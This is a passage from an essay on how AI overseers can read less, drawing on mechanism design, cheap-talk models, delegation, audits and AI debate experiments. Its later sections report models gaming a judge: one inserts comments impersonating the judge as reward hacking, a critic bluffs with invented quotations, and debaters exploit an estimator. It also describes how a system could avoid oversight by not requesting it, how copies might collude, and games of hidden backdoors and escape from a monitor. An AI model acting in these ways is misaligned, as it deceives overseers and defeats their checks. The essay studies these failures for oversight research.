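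Rubinstein and colleagues proved that moving from the ex post to the dominant-strategy standard can bring another exponential increase in the communication needed. Suppose Ana speaks first, and Ben plans to treat her well or badly depending on what she says. Ana may then lie to avoid bad treatment. A protocol can prevent this by making Ben commit before he hears Ana, or by guaranteeing her a good result whatever he does. Either way, it loses some of the reduction in communication that comes from letting each message respond to the last.

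*The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) shows how demanding this can be in auctions where buyers regard the items as substitutes. Ex post protocols can find the best allocation with a moderate amount of communication. Deterministic protocols that meet the dominant-strategy standard cannot guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best total value with a similar amount. For a given amount of communication, the bound on this loss doubles only when the number of items increases 128-fold. The stricter standard would matter to an overseer who could not assume that several AI systems would respond to one another sensibly.

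### Parties who know one another's preferences

In these examples, each party has information that nobody else has. *Nash implementation with little communication* (Segal, 2010) instead studies parties who all know one another's preferences, while the outsider who carries out their decision knows none of them. If the parties were honest, the outsider could ask one of them for the right outcome. For selfish parties, Segal looked for rules under which every Nash equilibrium produces a right outcome. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

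When everybody sends a single message at the same time, this shared knowledge barely reduces the communication needed. Each party could obtain other outcomes by changing its message, but in equilibrium it prefers none of them to the actual outcome. Those other outcomes form a budget set, so the messages must prove as much as the oracle's announcement does when honest parties verify an outcome. The message space must therefore be at least as large as the one needed for that verification.

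Segal also designed a one-stage mechanism that comes close to this minimum. Two parties each describe everybody's budget sets, and every party names an outcome and a number. With *N* parties and *K* outcomes, this takes twice as many bits as verification, plus *N* × (log₂ *K* + log₂ *N*) bits. If three districts, whose preferences could be anything, want an efficient choice among 1,048,576 flood schemes, verification takes about 1.66 million bits, because the announcement must place every rejected scheme in some district's budget set.

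With more stages, the parties no longer have to write out these sets. Segal's mechanism works like this:

1. Three parties each propose a scheme, and every party names a number from 1 to *N*. If the proposals match and every number is 1, the scheme goes ahead.
2. If exactly one party breaks this pattern, it becomes the challenger. It names a rival scheme, which the others see, and a fallback scheme, which they do not.
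3. The others among the three proposers each list the parties that may switch to the rival scheme, without being told who the challenger is. If the lists match and include the challenger, the rival scheme goes ahead. If they match but leave the challenger out, the original scheme stays. If they differ, the challenger gets the fallback scheme.

If more than one party breaks the pattern, a formula uses the numbers to pick one party, which then chooses any scheme.

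When the goal is efficiency, every list must name at least one party. Suppose the districts propose scheme A, and scheme B would be better for North and East but worse for West. The others can list West alone, which does not want to switch to B. If B were better for all three, any district on the list would gain by challenging, so A could not be an equilibrium. Giving different lists would not make A an equilibrium either, because a challenger could then have any scheme it liked.

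However the parties play, they name at most five schemes, three in the first stage and two in the second. The numbers and lists add at most 4*N* × log₂ *N* bits, with the logarithm rounded up. For the three districts, the total is 5 × 20 + 24 = 124 bits instead of 1.66 million. Segal also describes a two-stage version, in which the parties prepare their challenges in advance and name 2*N* + 3 schemes, or nine for three districts. The budget sets still exist in the parties' plans for answering every possible challenge, but a single run reveals which sets contain a scheme for only one scheme.

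The savings depend on the parties knowing one another's preferences. If East did not know that West disliked B, it could not tell whom to list. When preferences are private, the lower bounds for honest parties apply no matter how many stages the mechanism has. The mechanism also requires at least three parties, and any scheme that all but one of them rank first must count as acceptable.

Cross-examination in debate similarly reduces how much the judge must read, because both debaters know the whole input, just as Segal's parties all know the preferences. Two debaters are enough because the judge can check the disputed gate without trusting either of them. Segal's theorem does not directly cover this case, because his outsider cannot check anything directly and has to compare what the parties say.

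Segal's mechanism is also vulnerable to collusion, because a Nash equilibrium rules out only changes that one party makes alone. Two of the three districts could agree to name numbers that make the formula pick one of them. That district could then impose any scheme it wanted.

### What biased advisers can convey

An overseer with only one informed adviser has nobody to challenge what the adviser says. In a model that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the adviser knows which level, between 0 and 1, is best for the overseer, but wants the overseer to choose one that is higher by a fixed amount *b*. Talking is free, and the overseer can neither check the advice nor pay for it. In the standard example, all levels are equally likely to be best for the overseer, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and the one it wants.

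If *b* is 0.1, the overseer cannot trust exact figures, because the adviser would always exaggerate. But the adviser can credibly say "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high". The overseer then chooses the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who knows that the right level is 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between those choices. The adviser prefers "low" when the right level is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie about which range the level is in.

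The adviser can use *n* different messages only if 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* is less than 1. For *b* = 0.01, the limit is seven messages, which carry less than 3 bits. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the adviser can convey nothing. Asking for a longer report would not help, since the overseer would have no reason to believe the extra detail.

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001, for a similar model, that hearing a second adviser after the first helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never helps if both are biased the same way.

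*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (Vaccari, 2022) studies advisers who know the facts and can misreport them at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. Suppose a city should build a flood barrier if its net benefit is zero or more. The advisers are a builder, who would gain $3 million from the project, and a landowner, who would lose $3 million. Each must spend $1 million on false evidence for every $1 million by which they misstate the benefit.

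The builder reports first, in public. If the builder reports a net loss, the city does not build. Otherwise it builds, unless the landowner then reports a net loss of at least $3 million. If the barrier would really cause a net loss of $1 million, the builder could spend $2 million to report a benefit of $1 million, but the landowner would then spend $2 million to report a loss of $3 million and stop the project. If the barrier would really bring a benefit of $1 million, the landowner would have to spend $4 million to report a loss of $3 million, which is more than the landowner would save by stopping the project. Both advisers therefore tell the truth, and the city needs to read only two numbers.

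The order matters because the landowner needs to exaggerate only if the builder has lied. If they reported at the same time, the landowner would have to exaggerate real losses in case the builder was lying.

Two builders would also be honest if the city refused to build whenever their reports differed, since neither could succeed with a lie unless the other told the same one. But if they could talk beforehand, both could report a benefit of $1 million when the truth was a loss of $1 million. Each would spend $2 million to gain $3 million, and neither would want to back out. Among the simple arrangements Vaccari considered, only having opponents report publicly, one after the other, prevents such deals without anyone spending money on lies. The model does not let advisers pay one another or make binding promises, so it does not cover opponents who trade favours from one decision to the next.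 It also requires lying to cost money, because if false evidence were free, the landowner could always report a large enough loss to stop the project.

### When a listener can hear only two arguments

Debaters who cannot lie can still mislead a listener by choosing which facts to mention. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) imagined five pieces of evidence, each supporting one of two debaters. There are 2^5 = 32 possible states, and the debater with at least three pieces should win. The debaters know all the evidence, but the listener can hear only two pieces. A debater can reveal only genuine evidence in their own favour.

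The number of states that the listener decides wrongly depends on the rule for the debate:

| Rule | States decided wrongly, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater speaks and wins with any two pieces | 10 |
| One debater speaks and wins with two consecutively numbered pieces | 5 |
| One debater speaks and wins with two pieces from 1, 2 and 3, or with 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both debaters present one piece at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
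| One debater presents a piece and the other replies with one, under the best rule | 3 |

For simultaneous debate, the figure is an expected number of mistakes, because under the rule that achieves it, the listener has a 50% chance of being wrong in each of ten states. When only one debater speaks, the lowest possible number is four.

In the best sequential debate, the second debater wins only by giving one of these replies:

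| First debater's evidence | Replies that defeat it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If only pieces 1 and 3 support the first debater, the second can answer 1 with 2, or 3 with 4, and rightly wins. The rule makes three errors. If only 1 and 2 support the first debater, the first presents 1 and wrongly wins, because the second does not have 2. The first also wrongly wins if only 3 and 4 support their side. If 1, 3 and 5 support the first debater, the first should win but loses, because the second can answer any of the three.

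The listener learns from what the second debater fails to say as well as from the evidence itself. Under this rule, 1 and 3 do not defeat each other, although every piece of evidence counts equally towards the right answer. Glazer and Rubinstein found a similar pattern in people's intuitions. When they asked 58 students how to answer an expert's report that one television channel was better on Tuesday, 69% thought a report about Wednesday would be more persuasive than an equally good one about Thursday.

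In this model, adding an opponent only reduces the number of states in which the listener errs from four to three. Hearing one more piece of evidence would eliminate the errors, because the listener could ask one debater for three supporting pieces. Cross-examination saves far more reading because the first debater has to commit to a complete account, and one visible error is enough to defeat it.

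### When rivalry can replace reading

An overseer can read much less when two informed parties compete, if they do not collude and each can expose the other's errors in a form the overseer can check. With only one informed party, the overseer may have to read hundreds of thousands of bits, as in the reservoir example, or get less than 3 bits of credible advice, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

Two copies of the same AI model would probably know much the same things, which helps meet the requirement that both be informed. But they might also overlook the same errors, and each could predict the other well enough to cooperate without exchanging messages. Rewarding only the winner gives them opposing goals within a debate, but they may still share other goals.

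An experiment could test how well rivalry between AI systems exposes errors. Researchers would train one system to hide errors in long records and reward a second for exposing them. The researchers would know where the errors were but would not tell the judge. As the records grew from thousands of bits to billions, the amount the judge read would grow only with the logarithm of their length. Some trials would use copies of the same model, let the two systems communicate, and include errors that both would benefit from hiding.

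If the second system still exposed almost every important error in the longest records, including errors both systems had a reason to hide, that would be strong evidence that rivalry between systems can replace reading by overseers for systems and tasks of that kind. If it exposed a smaller share of those errors as the records grew or as cooperation between the systems became easier, overseers would need to read more or find another way to check the systems' work.

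## How much is saved by accepting a good outcome instead of the best one?

Overseers who cannot count on rival systems to expose errors may still be able to read less if they accept a good outcome instead of the best one. Dividing 30 items takes a billion prices when the parties will accept only the best division. If they would accept 99% of its value, or even half, the communication needed may fall to almost nothing or hardly fall at all, depending on how the parts of the decision interact.

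### How the parts fit together

Suppose two districts, East and West, must divide 1,048,576 identical sandbags. Each values the full stock at 1 and any smaller number of bags between 0 and 1, and more bags are never worse. Nisan and Segal proved that finding the best division requires communicating as many real numbers as there are bags, because any single bag might be the one that closes the last gap in a wall.

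Finding a division with at least 99% of the best total value takes only about 2,000 bits. East rounds its values down to the nearest hundredth, so they rise from 0 to 1 in 100 steps. It then tells West how many bags it needs to reach each step, using 20 bits per step, and West chooses the division. Rounding loses less than 0.01 of the total value, and the best division is worth at least 1, since one district could take everything.

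Doubling the number of bags adds 1 bit per step, so for any fixed accuracy the message grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. But halving the error doubles the number of steps, and Nisan and Segal's bound implies that coming within one part in four million of the best would take at least a million bits. An error that is small relative to total value can also be large relative to net gain. If a flood scheme is worth $100 million and costs $99 million, a 1% error in its value could wipe out the gain.

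Different items can still be easy to divide if they are substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one never makes a buyer give up another. Two makes of pump might be substitutes, but a left and a right glove are not. With substitutes, one price per item is enough to prove that a division is best, because a buyer can add up item prices to get the price of any bundle. So 30 items need 30 prices instead of a billion. Nisan and Segal also describe a way to find nearly correct prices in which adding digits of accuracy takes relatively few bits.

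A slightly weaker condition is that each item adds less value the more a party already has. Under this condition, with 30 items and two parties, guaranteeing more than 98.3% of the best value takes at least 155 million bits, while guaranteeing half of it takes only 60 numbers. The parties go through the items in a fixed order. For each item, both parties report how much it would add to what they already have, and the item goes to whoever would gain more.

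This procedure can do almost as badly as its guarantee allows. Suppose East gains 10 from either of two pumps but nothing more from having both, while West gains 9 from the first pump and cannot use the second. East gets the first pump because 10 is more than 9, and the second pump is then useless to both. The total is 10, but giving the first pump to West and the second to East would have produced 19.

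When any valuations are possible, accepting a good outcome instead of the best one may save very little communication. Suppose two districts, East and West, must divide 40 different pieces of equipment. Either district is safe with more than 20 pieces and unsafe with fewer, and with exactly 20 its safety depends on which ones it has. Giving everything to one district protects only that district. To protect both, East must get 20 pieces that keep it safe while the remaining 20 keep West safe, so the districts again have to find a match between two private lists. Swapping a single piece can make a working set fail, so finding a set that is almost right doesn't help.

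Any protocol that guarantees more than half the best value must therefore find such a match whenever one exists. Nisan and Segal's bound implies that this takes about 138 billion bits for 40 items, which they calculate would take 164 years to type. Selling everything as one bundle to the higher bidder guarantees half the best value and takes only two bids.

| What is known about two parties' values for 30 items | Numbers needed for the best division | Communication needed for a good division |
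|---|---|---|
| Only the number of items matters | 30 | For a fixed accuracy, grows with the logarithm of the number of items |
| Items are substitutes | 30 | Grows slowly as accuracy rises |
| Each extra item adds less value | At least 155 million | 60 numbers for half the best value; at least 155 million bits for more than 98.3% |
| Nothing beyond "more is never worse" | Over 1 billion | Two bids for half the best value; at least 155 million bits for more than half |

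These figures are for the worst case, but the average case is not always better. Nisan and Segal proved that for some probability distributions, even beating the single-bundle sale on average takes a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items. They don't claim these distributions are realistic, and the parties' values in them may be correlated. For two parties with independent values, they proved a similar result only for protocols that achieve at least 99.5% of the best average value.

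The bound also weakens as more parties take part. With three parties, selling all the items as a single bundle guarantees a third of the best value. The formula for the minimum communication needed to beat that third gives less than 1 bit for 40 items, which rules out nothing, but about 340 million bits for 400 items.

### One bit from each party

A decision that depends on a single number from each party can be nearly perfect with very short messages. *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication* (Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal, 2007) studies the sale of one object when each bidder must choose from only a few possible messages.

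Suppose Ana and Ben each value an object at some amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely, and each can send 1 bit. In the best arrangement, Ana says "high" if her value is above 1/3, and Ben says "high" if his is above 2/3. Ana gets the object if she says "high" and Ben says "low", and otherwise Ben gets it.

This can go wrong only if both values fall in the same third of the range, which happens a third of the time. Even then, the person who values the object more gets it half the time, so the wrong person gets it a sixth of the time. The average loss in those cases is 1/9, so the overall loss is 1/6 × 1/9 = 1/54. The winner's average value is 0.648, compared with 0.667 under full communication and 0.5 if the object goes to someone at random.

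This rule loses less than half as much as one that gives both bidders the same threshold and settles ties with a coin. It also needs no extra bits to keep them honest. Ana pays 1/3 if she wins, and Ben pays 2/3 if he wins after Ana says "high" and nothing if he wins after she says "low", so neither can gain by lying, whatever the other does.

With *k* possible messages each, the smallest possible loss is

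1 / (6 × (2*k* − 1)²).

| Bits from each person | Possible messages | Average loss | Share of the best average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1667 | 75% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0185 | 97.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0034 | 99.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0007 | 99.9% |

After the first few bits, each extra bit cuts the loss to about a quarter, because it roughly halves both the chance of a mistake and the size of a typical one. Letting Ben hear Ana's bit before he sends his own improves the result only a little, to about 98% of the best value.

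The designer must know how likely different values are to set the thresholds. Without this knowledge, or if the two values are correlated, Blumrosen and colleagues show that the guaranteed loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/*k*. Sixteen messages might then leave a loss of several percent. Short messages work here because the parties make mistakes only when their values are close, so the mistakes lose little. A mistake in the equipment example could do much more harm, because a district's safety depends on whether the set works.

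### Setting limits and letting the system choose

An overseer can also avoid reading reports by deciding in advance what the system may do. Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* helped start economic research on this arrangement, in which one party sets the permitted actions and a better-informed party chooses among them. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that the best set to permit is an unbroken range if the two parties' preferences are similar enough.

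*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems, using a cap that could represent a limit on spending or tool use. In one example, the system's preferred level is always 0.25 higher than the right one, and the cap is 0.7. The system operates at its preferred level until the right level reaches 0.45, and above that it stays at the cap.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a bias of 0.25 is just enough to make advice worthless. Under the same assumptions, an overseer who ignores the system and always chooses 0.5 loses 0.083 on average. The cap, a single number set in advance, halves that loss to 0.042 without the overseer reading anything.

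To choose the cap, the overseer has to know roughly which way the system is biased and by how much. An overseer who thought the bias was 0.1 would set the cap at 0.9. If the bias were really 0.5, the average loss would be 0.142, much higher than if the overseer ignored the system.

Sometimes the overseer cannot tell whether the system is helpful or hostile. *Friend or Foe* (2025) looks for ways to structure such a system's information and discretion that limit the harm if it is hostile. A permitted set should therefore include only actions the overseer could tolerate, because a hostile system would choose the worst of them.

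The standard is less strict if the overseer can estimate the odds. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), an overseer who is willing to delegate every possible decision to a system needs its values to match their own almost perfectly. But an imperfectly aligned system that can take on problems others cannot may be a better choice on average than a perfectly aligned system that can handle fewer problems.

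Kleiner shows in *Optimal delegation* that a permitted set is often still the best arrangement when actions have many dimensions, though the set may then be harder to describe. In the flood example, the overseer could fix ten of the 20 yes-or-no decisions and leave the other ten to the system. This permits 1,024 schemes and takes at most 32 bits to describe. If each scheme has an independent 1% chance of being feasible, there is a 99.997% chance that at least one is.

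Settling for a good scheme avoids most of the million bits because the overseer does not have to list the acceptable schemes outside this set. The overseer must still know that all 1,024 schemes in the set are acceptable. If the acceptable schemes follow no simple pattern, such a set may not exist.

### When a veto or a default is enough

With a veto, the overseer can judge one proposal instead of describing all the acceptable ones in advance. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) gives the example of companies that look for a way to structure a merger and a regulator that accepts or rejects their proposal. The regulator decides which proposals are eligible, and the companies search for the eligible one that suits them best.

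Suppose a system can find ten flood schemes. Each scheme's value to the overseer is independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The overseer accepts any scheme worth at least 0.8 and otherwise does nothing, which is worth 0. At least one scheme qualifies 89% of the time. Even if the system always proposes the qualifying scheme that the overseer likes least, the average result is at least 0.71. The best of the ten would average 0.91.

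This works only if the overseer can recognize a scheme worth 0.8, knows roughly what values to expect, and can accept the result of rejecting a proposal. The system must also have a reason to propose a qualifying scheme instead of holding out for one it prefers. *Delegated Online Search* (2022) studies this problem when options appear one at a time. Suppose the best option is worth 1,000 times as much to the searcher as the worst. Ignoring constant factors, a principal who can see what each proposal is worth to the searcher is guaranteed about a third of the best achievable value. If the principal cannot see this, in some cases they can get no more than about a thousandth.

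A veto also gives little control to someone who cannot judge the proposals. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which depends on who has the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that choose which options managers see and how to describe the trade-offs. Such a system can gain real authority even if managers approve every decision.

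If the overseer can rely on a safe default, such as doing nothing, the system can fall back on it whenever an action looks risky. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, combine this idea with several weaker overseers, which may be AI models, that score each possible action. The further an action's scores are from those of the default, the larger its penalty. A number λ sets how much the penalty counts, and after each action the method updates it:

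new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

Here the loss is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5%, each harmful action raises λ by 0.95η and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05η. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel out one harmful action, which keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below one in 20. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rates of harm closely matched their targets.

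The guarantee requires a default that is safe enough to meet the target. It also requires a person or system to detect each harm after it happens, because λ rises only in response to harm.

### Rationing human time

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper on amplification, argues that oversight is mostly a trade-off between quality and human time. He thinks the main difficulty is that AI systems take a great many actions, each of which a person could judge given enough time. He considers this more central than judging actions too subtle for any human to understand, which is how people often describe the purpose of scalable oversight. Better methods would let overseers judge actions more accurately in the same amount of time, or equally well in less.

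For example, suppose an AI system makes 10,000 changes to a program each week and its reviewers have 200 hours. They could spend 72 seconds on every change or 24 minutes on each of 500. Neither plan allows enough time for a change that takes a day to understand, although a reviewer could judge it given a day. The argument is strongest for systems not much more capable than people. For sufficiently subtle actions, a full judgement would take more resources than the whole project, so it makes little difference whether people could eventually understand them.

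Reviewers who can check only some actions need a way to choose which. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), Overman and Bayati let the AI system help choose. At each step, the system either acts or asks for oversight, while the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can change the action only if the system asks and the human chooses to oversee.

Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the system gains by acting more independently at a given step, the human is not left worse off. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both the same reward, and the result then follows almost immediately. They also show that, with a shared reward that penalizes requests, interventions and unsafe actions, if any safe way of working together exists, the safe one with the lowest total penalty is stable, meaning that neither side can reduce the penalties for oversight by changing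 its behaviour alone while keeping things safe.

Experiments tested the idea on simulated tasks with vague instructions, such as a request to make a first cryptocurrency trade without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. After training, the system asked for oversight at 99.4% of risky steps and only 3.9% of safe ones. However, a second language model played the human. The experimenters had also marked the risky steps in advance and penalized harm there during training, so the result does not show that a system would recognize dangers nobody had identified. The method also relies on the system to request oversight, so a system could avoid oversight by not asking.

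Random audits do not depend on the system's willingness to ask. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) simulates a learning system that receives ratings from ten evaluators. Two are honest, three are honest in some situations and reverse their ratings in others, and five approve of everything. The system learns when to trust each evaluator from occasional audits that reveal whether an action was really good.

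Auditing about one interaction in 20 was enough for the system to learn well, and more audits added little. With fewer than one in 100, it failed to learn which evaluators to trust. Ratings alone could not settle this, because if two evaluators call an action good and eight call it bad, the two honest ones could be on either side. The one-in-20 figure comes from an artificial environment with fixed types of evaluator, so it is not a general rule for how much to audit.

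### Why sampling fails for rare, irreversible harms

Random checks are good at finding problems that happen repeatedly. If a system steals small sums 100 times and auditors check 5% of its actions, they have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one theft. They can then recover the money and restrict the system. But if the system does one disastrous thing once, the same audits have a 95% chance of missing it. To stop it 99% of the time, auditors would have to check 99% of all actions before they take effect.

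Auditors may not see a rare situation until many cases have passed. Ghasemi and Crowley show that the number of interactions needed grows in proportion to

1 / (audit rate × frequency of critical situations).

If auditors check one interaction in 20, and one in a million involves a critical situation, then in every 20 million interactions they see one critical situation on average and leave about 19 others unchecked.

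A clean audit record is also weak evidence that a system is safe. To be 95% confident that a harm occurs less than once in a million actions, auditors would need to check about 3 million random actions without finding it. If they audit 5% of actions, the system would have to take 60 million actions for them to check that many. Adjusting caution after each harm does not solve the problem, because an irreversible disaster may leave no later actions to adjust.

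Overseers can do much better if they know which kinds of action are dangerous, and Nayebi's advice to concentrate on safety-critical situations depends on that knowledge. Suppose 10 of a system's 10,000 weekly actions open a city's main flood gates. Reviewing 500 random actions a week would cover one gate opening every two weeks on average. Requiring approval for every gate opening would cover all of them with 10 reviews a week. If those reviews were unreliable, the overseers could forbid the system from opening the gates.

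### What real decisions look like

How much information overseers can save therefore depends on whether the parts of real decisions can be judged separately, how common good outcomes are, and whether dangerous actions are recognizable in advance. The first two would be convenient to measure in software. Suppose an AI system proposes 20 changes to a program and engineers can accept or reject each one independently, giving 1,048,576 possible versions. Researchers could build 1,000 versions chosen at random, measure how well each works, and try to predict the results for other versions from 20 numbers, one for each change.

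If the predictions were accurate, reviewers could judge the changes one at a time. If accurate predictions also required a number for each pair of changes, reviewers would need 210 numbers, which is still manageable. If the predictions were still inaccurate, the program would be more like the equipment example, and settling for a good version would help only if good versions were common enough to find by trial or followed some other simple rule.

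Records of accidents and near misses could show whether overseers can recognize dangerous actions. Before looking at the records, overseers would list the kinds of action they consider dangerous, and researchers would count how many serious harms came from actions on the list. If nearly all did, overseers could review those actions individually and sample the rest. If many irreversible harms came from actions that seemed routine, overseers would have to check far more actions in advance or give the system less freedom.

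## Can overseers use the information they receive?

Reviewing every dangerous action in advance protects people only if the reviewers understand what they are reviewing. In communication complexity, a message counts as received once its bits arrive, and the receiver can do unlimited computation. But people and weaker AI models can read the decisive fact and still make the wrong decision.

Researchers can study this question directly with debate experiments, in which they show a judge a transcript and compare the judge's verdict with a known answer.

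### When the judge cannot see the evidence

In the early experiments, the judge lacked information as well as skill. The standard test used stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words, which the debaters had read and could quote. The judge saw only a question, the possible answers and the debate. Researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that has an even chance of being wrong.

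The first debates of this kind, with only one or two turns, did not make judges significantly more accurate. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researchers then hired half of New York University's debate team, and judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same with AI debaters. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Later that year, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that training debaters against copies of themselves made the judge more accurate, whereas training consultants did not.

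Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind also tested debate in 2024. On tasks with no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage on the story questions also shrinks when the judge can read the story. Some of the early gains therefore came from debaters fetching quotations, which helps an overseer who cannot open a record much more than one who has the record but cannot follow it.

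### When the judge can see the task and the answer

Elasky and colleagues tested the second situation with programming problems and logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. A weaker model, the judge, saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. In the debate version, the stronger model also played a critic, which said whether it agreed and why.

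The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
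| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's points independently. In the other two, the judge tended to summarize the critic's points instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues attribute these null results to the judges failing to use the signal rather than failing to receive it. But the critics in those pairs were also no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so they provided little useful signal. Five pairs are too few to separate the two explanations.

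Longer debates did not help. In the successful pairs, stopping after the critic's opening statement left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. On the programming problems, a second adviser arguing for a solution was no substitute for a critic.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports experiments with 507 people and with AI judges. Each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. About half started with a false belief about the wider topic. The participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each taking three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

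Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change, but people became more confident. The debate result is encouraging, although 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. People had some sense of when they had understood. In the debates that people judged individually or before a group discussion, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, and this rose to 74.0% when the judge reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

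AI judges reacted very differently to the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and many of the AI judges probably knew the facts already. That would explain small gains, but not why Gemma abandoned so many correct answers. The debates had a fixed length, so the experiment does not show whether people would have done better with 6,000 words than with 600.

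### When debaters learn to win

Training can change how debaters argue, and therefore how hard the judge's task is. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on hard mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. The judge read the question and the written solution, but not the private reasoning behind it.

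When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic to oppose it, the model learned to insert comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge became less reliable, and the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When a critic was trained alongside the model, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers produced a peak of 77.3%.

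With no word limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long arguments by writing more and more, and it won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also gave the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic now bluffed, inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply brought the solver's accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge. A reply had made no difference with the stronger judge, much as in Elasky and colleagues' tests. Extra rounds may therefore be worth reading mainly when the judge cannot see through a bluff without help.

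In another test, a critic trained with the correct answers learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its feedback was too noisy to learn from.

Trained debaters may also fail to play as the theory of debate assumes. The guarantees for prover-estimator debate apply when both sides play near-optimal strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game on questions about long passages. The debaters learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the strategies the rules reward and those that training can find. They argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, but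 they used small models, starting with one of about a billion parameters. In comparison runs without training, the estimator sometimes failed even to state a valid probability. The results are a reason to be cautious about relying on the theory, but they are weak evidence of how debaters with much greater capabilities would behave.

### Overseers who fall further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. AI models played four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight:

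- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret enemy among them.
- In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a harmful function hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis.

The models received Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the overseer's rating in a game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

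1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent is expected to win one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's rating in each game depends on its general ability, which they measure with ratings from a public chatbot comparison site. The game rating stays flat until the model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when extra ability no longer helps.

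They used these lines to study recursive oversight, which they call nested oversight. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, each point of general ability adds one point in the game, and the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal ability. If the first overseer oversees the final system directly, in a single step, oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, each succeeds 82% of the time, but all three succeed only 56% of the time. If the game gave overseers no advantage, a single step would be best, with a 9% chance of success.

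For the real games, Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps and the resulting chance of success across a 400-point gap:

| Game | Chance of success | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improve; debaters stay about the same |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improve, villagers faster |
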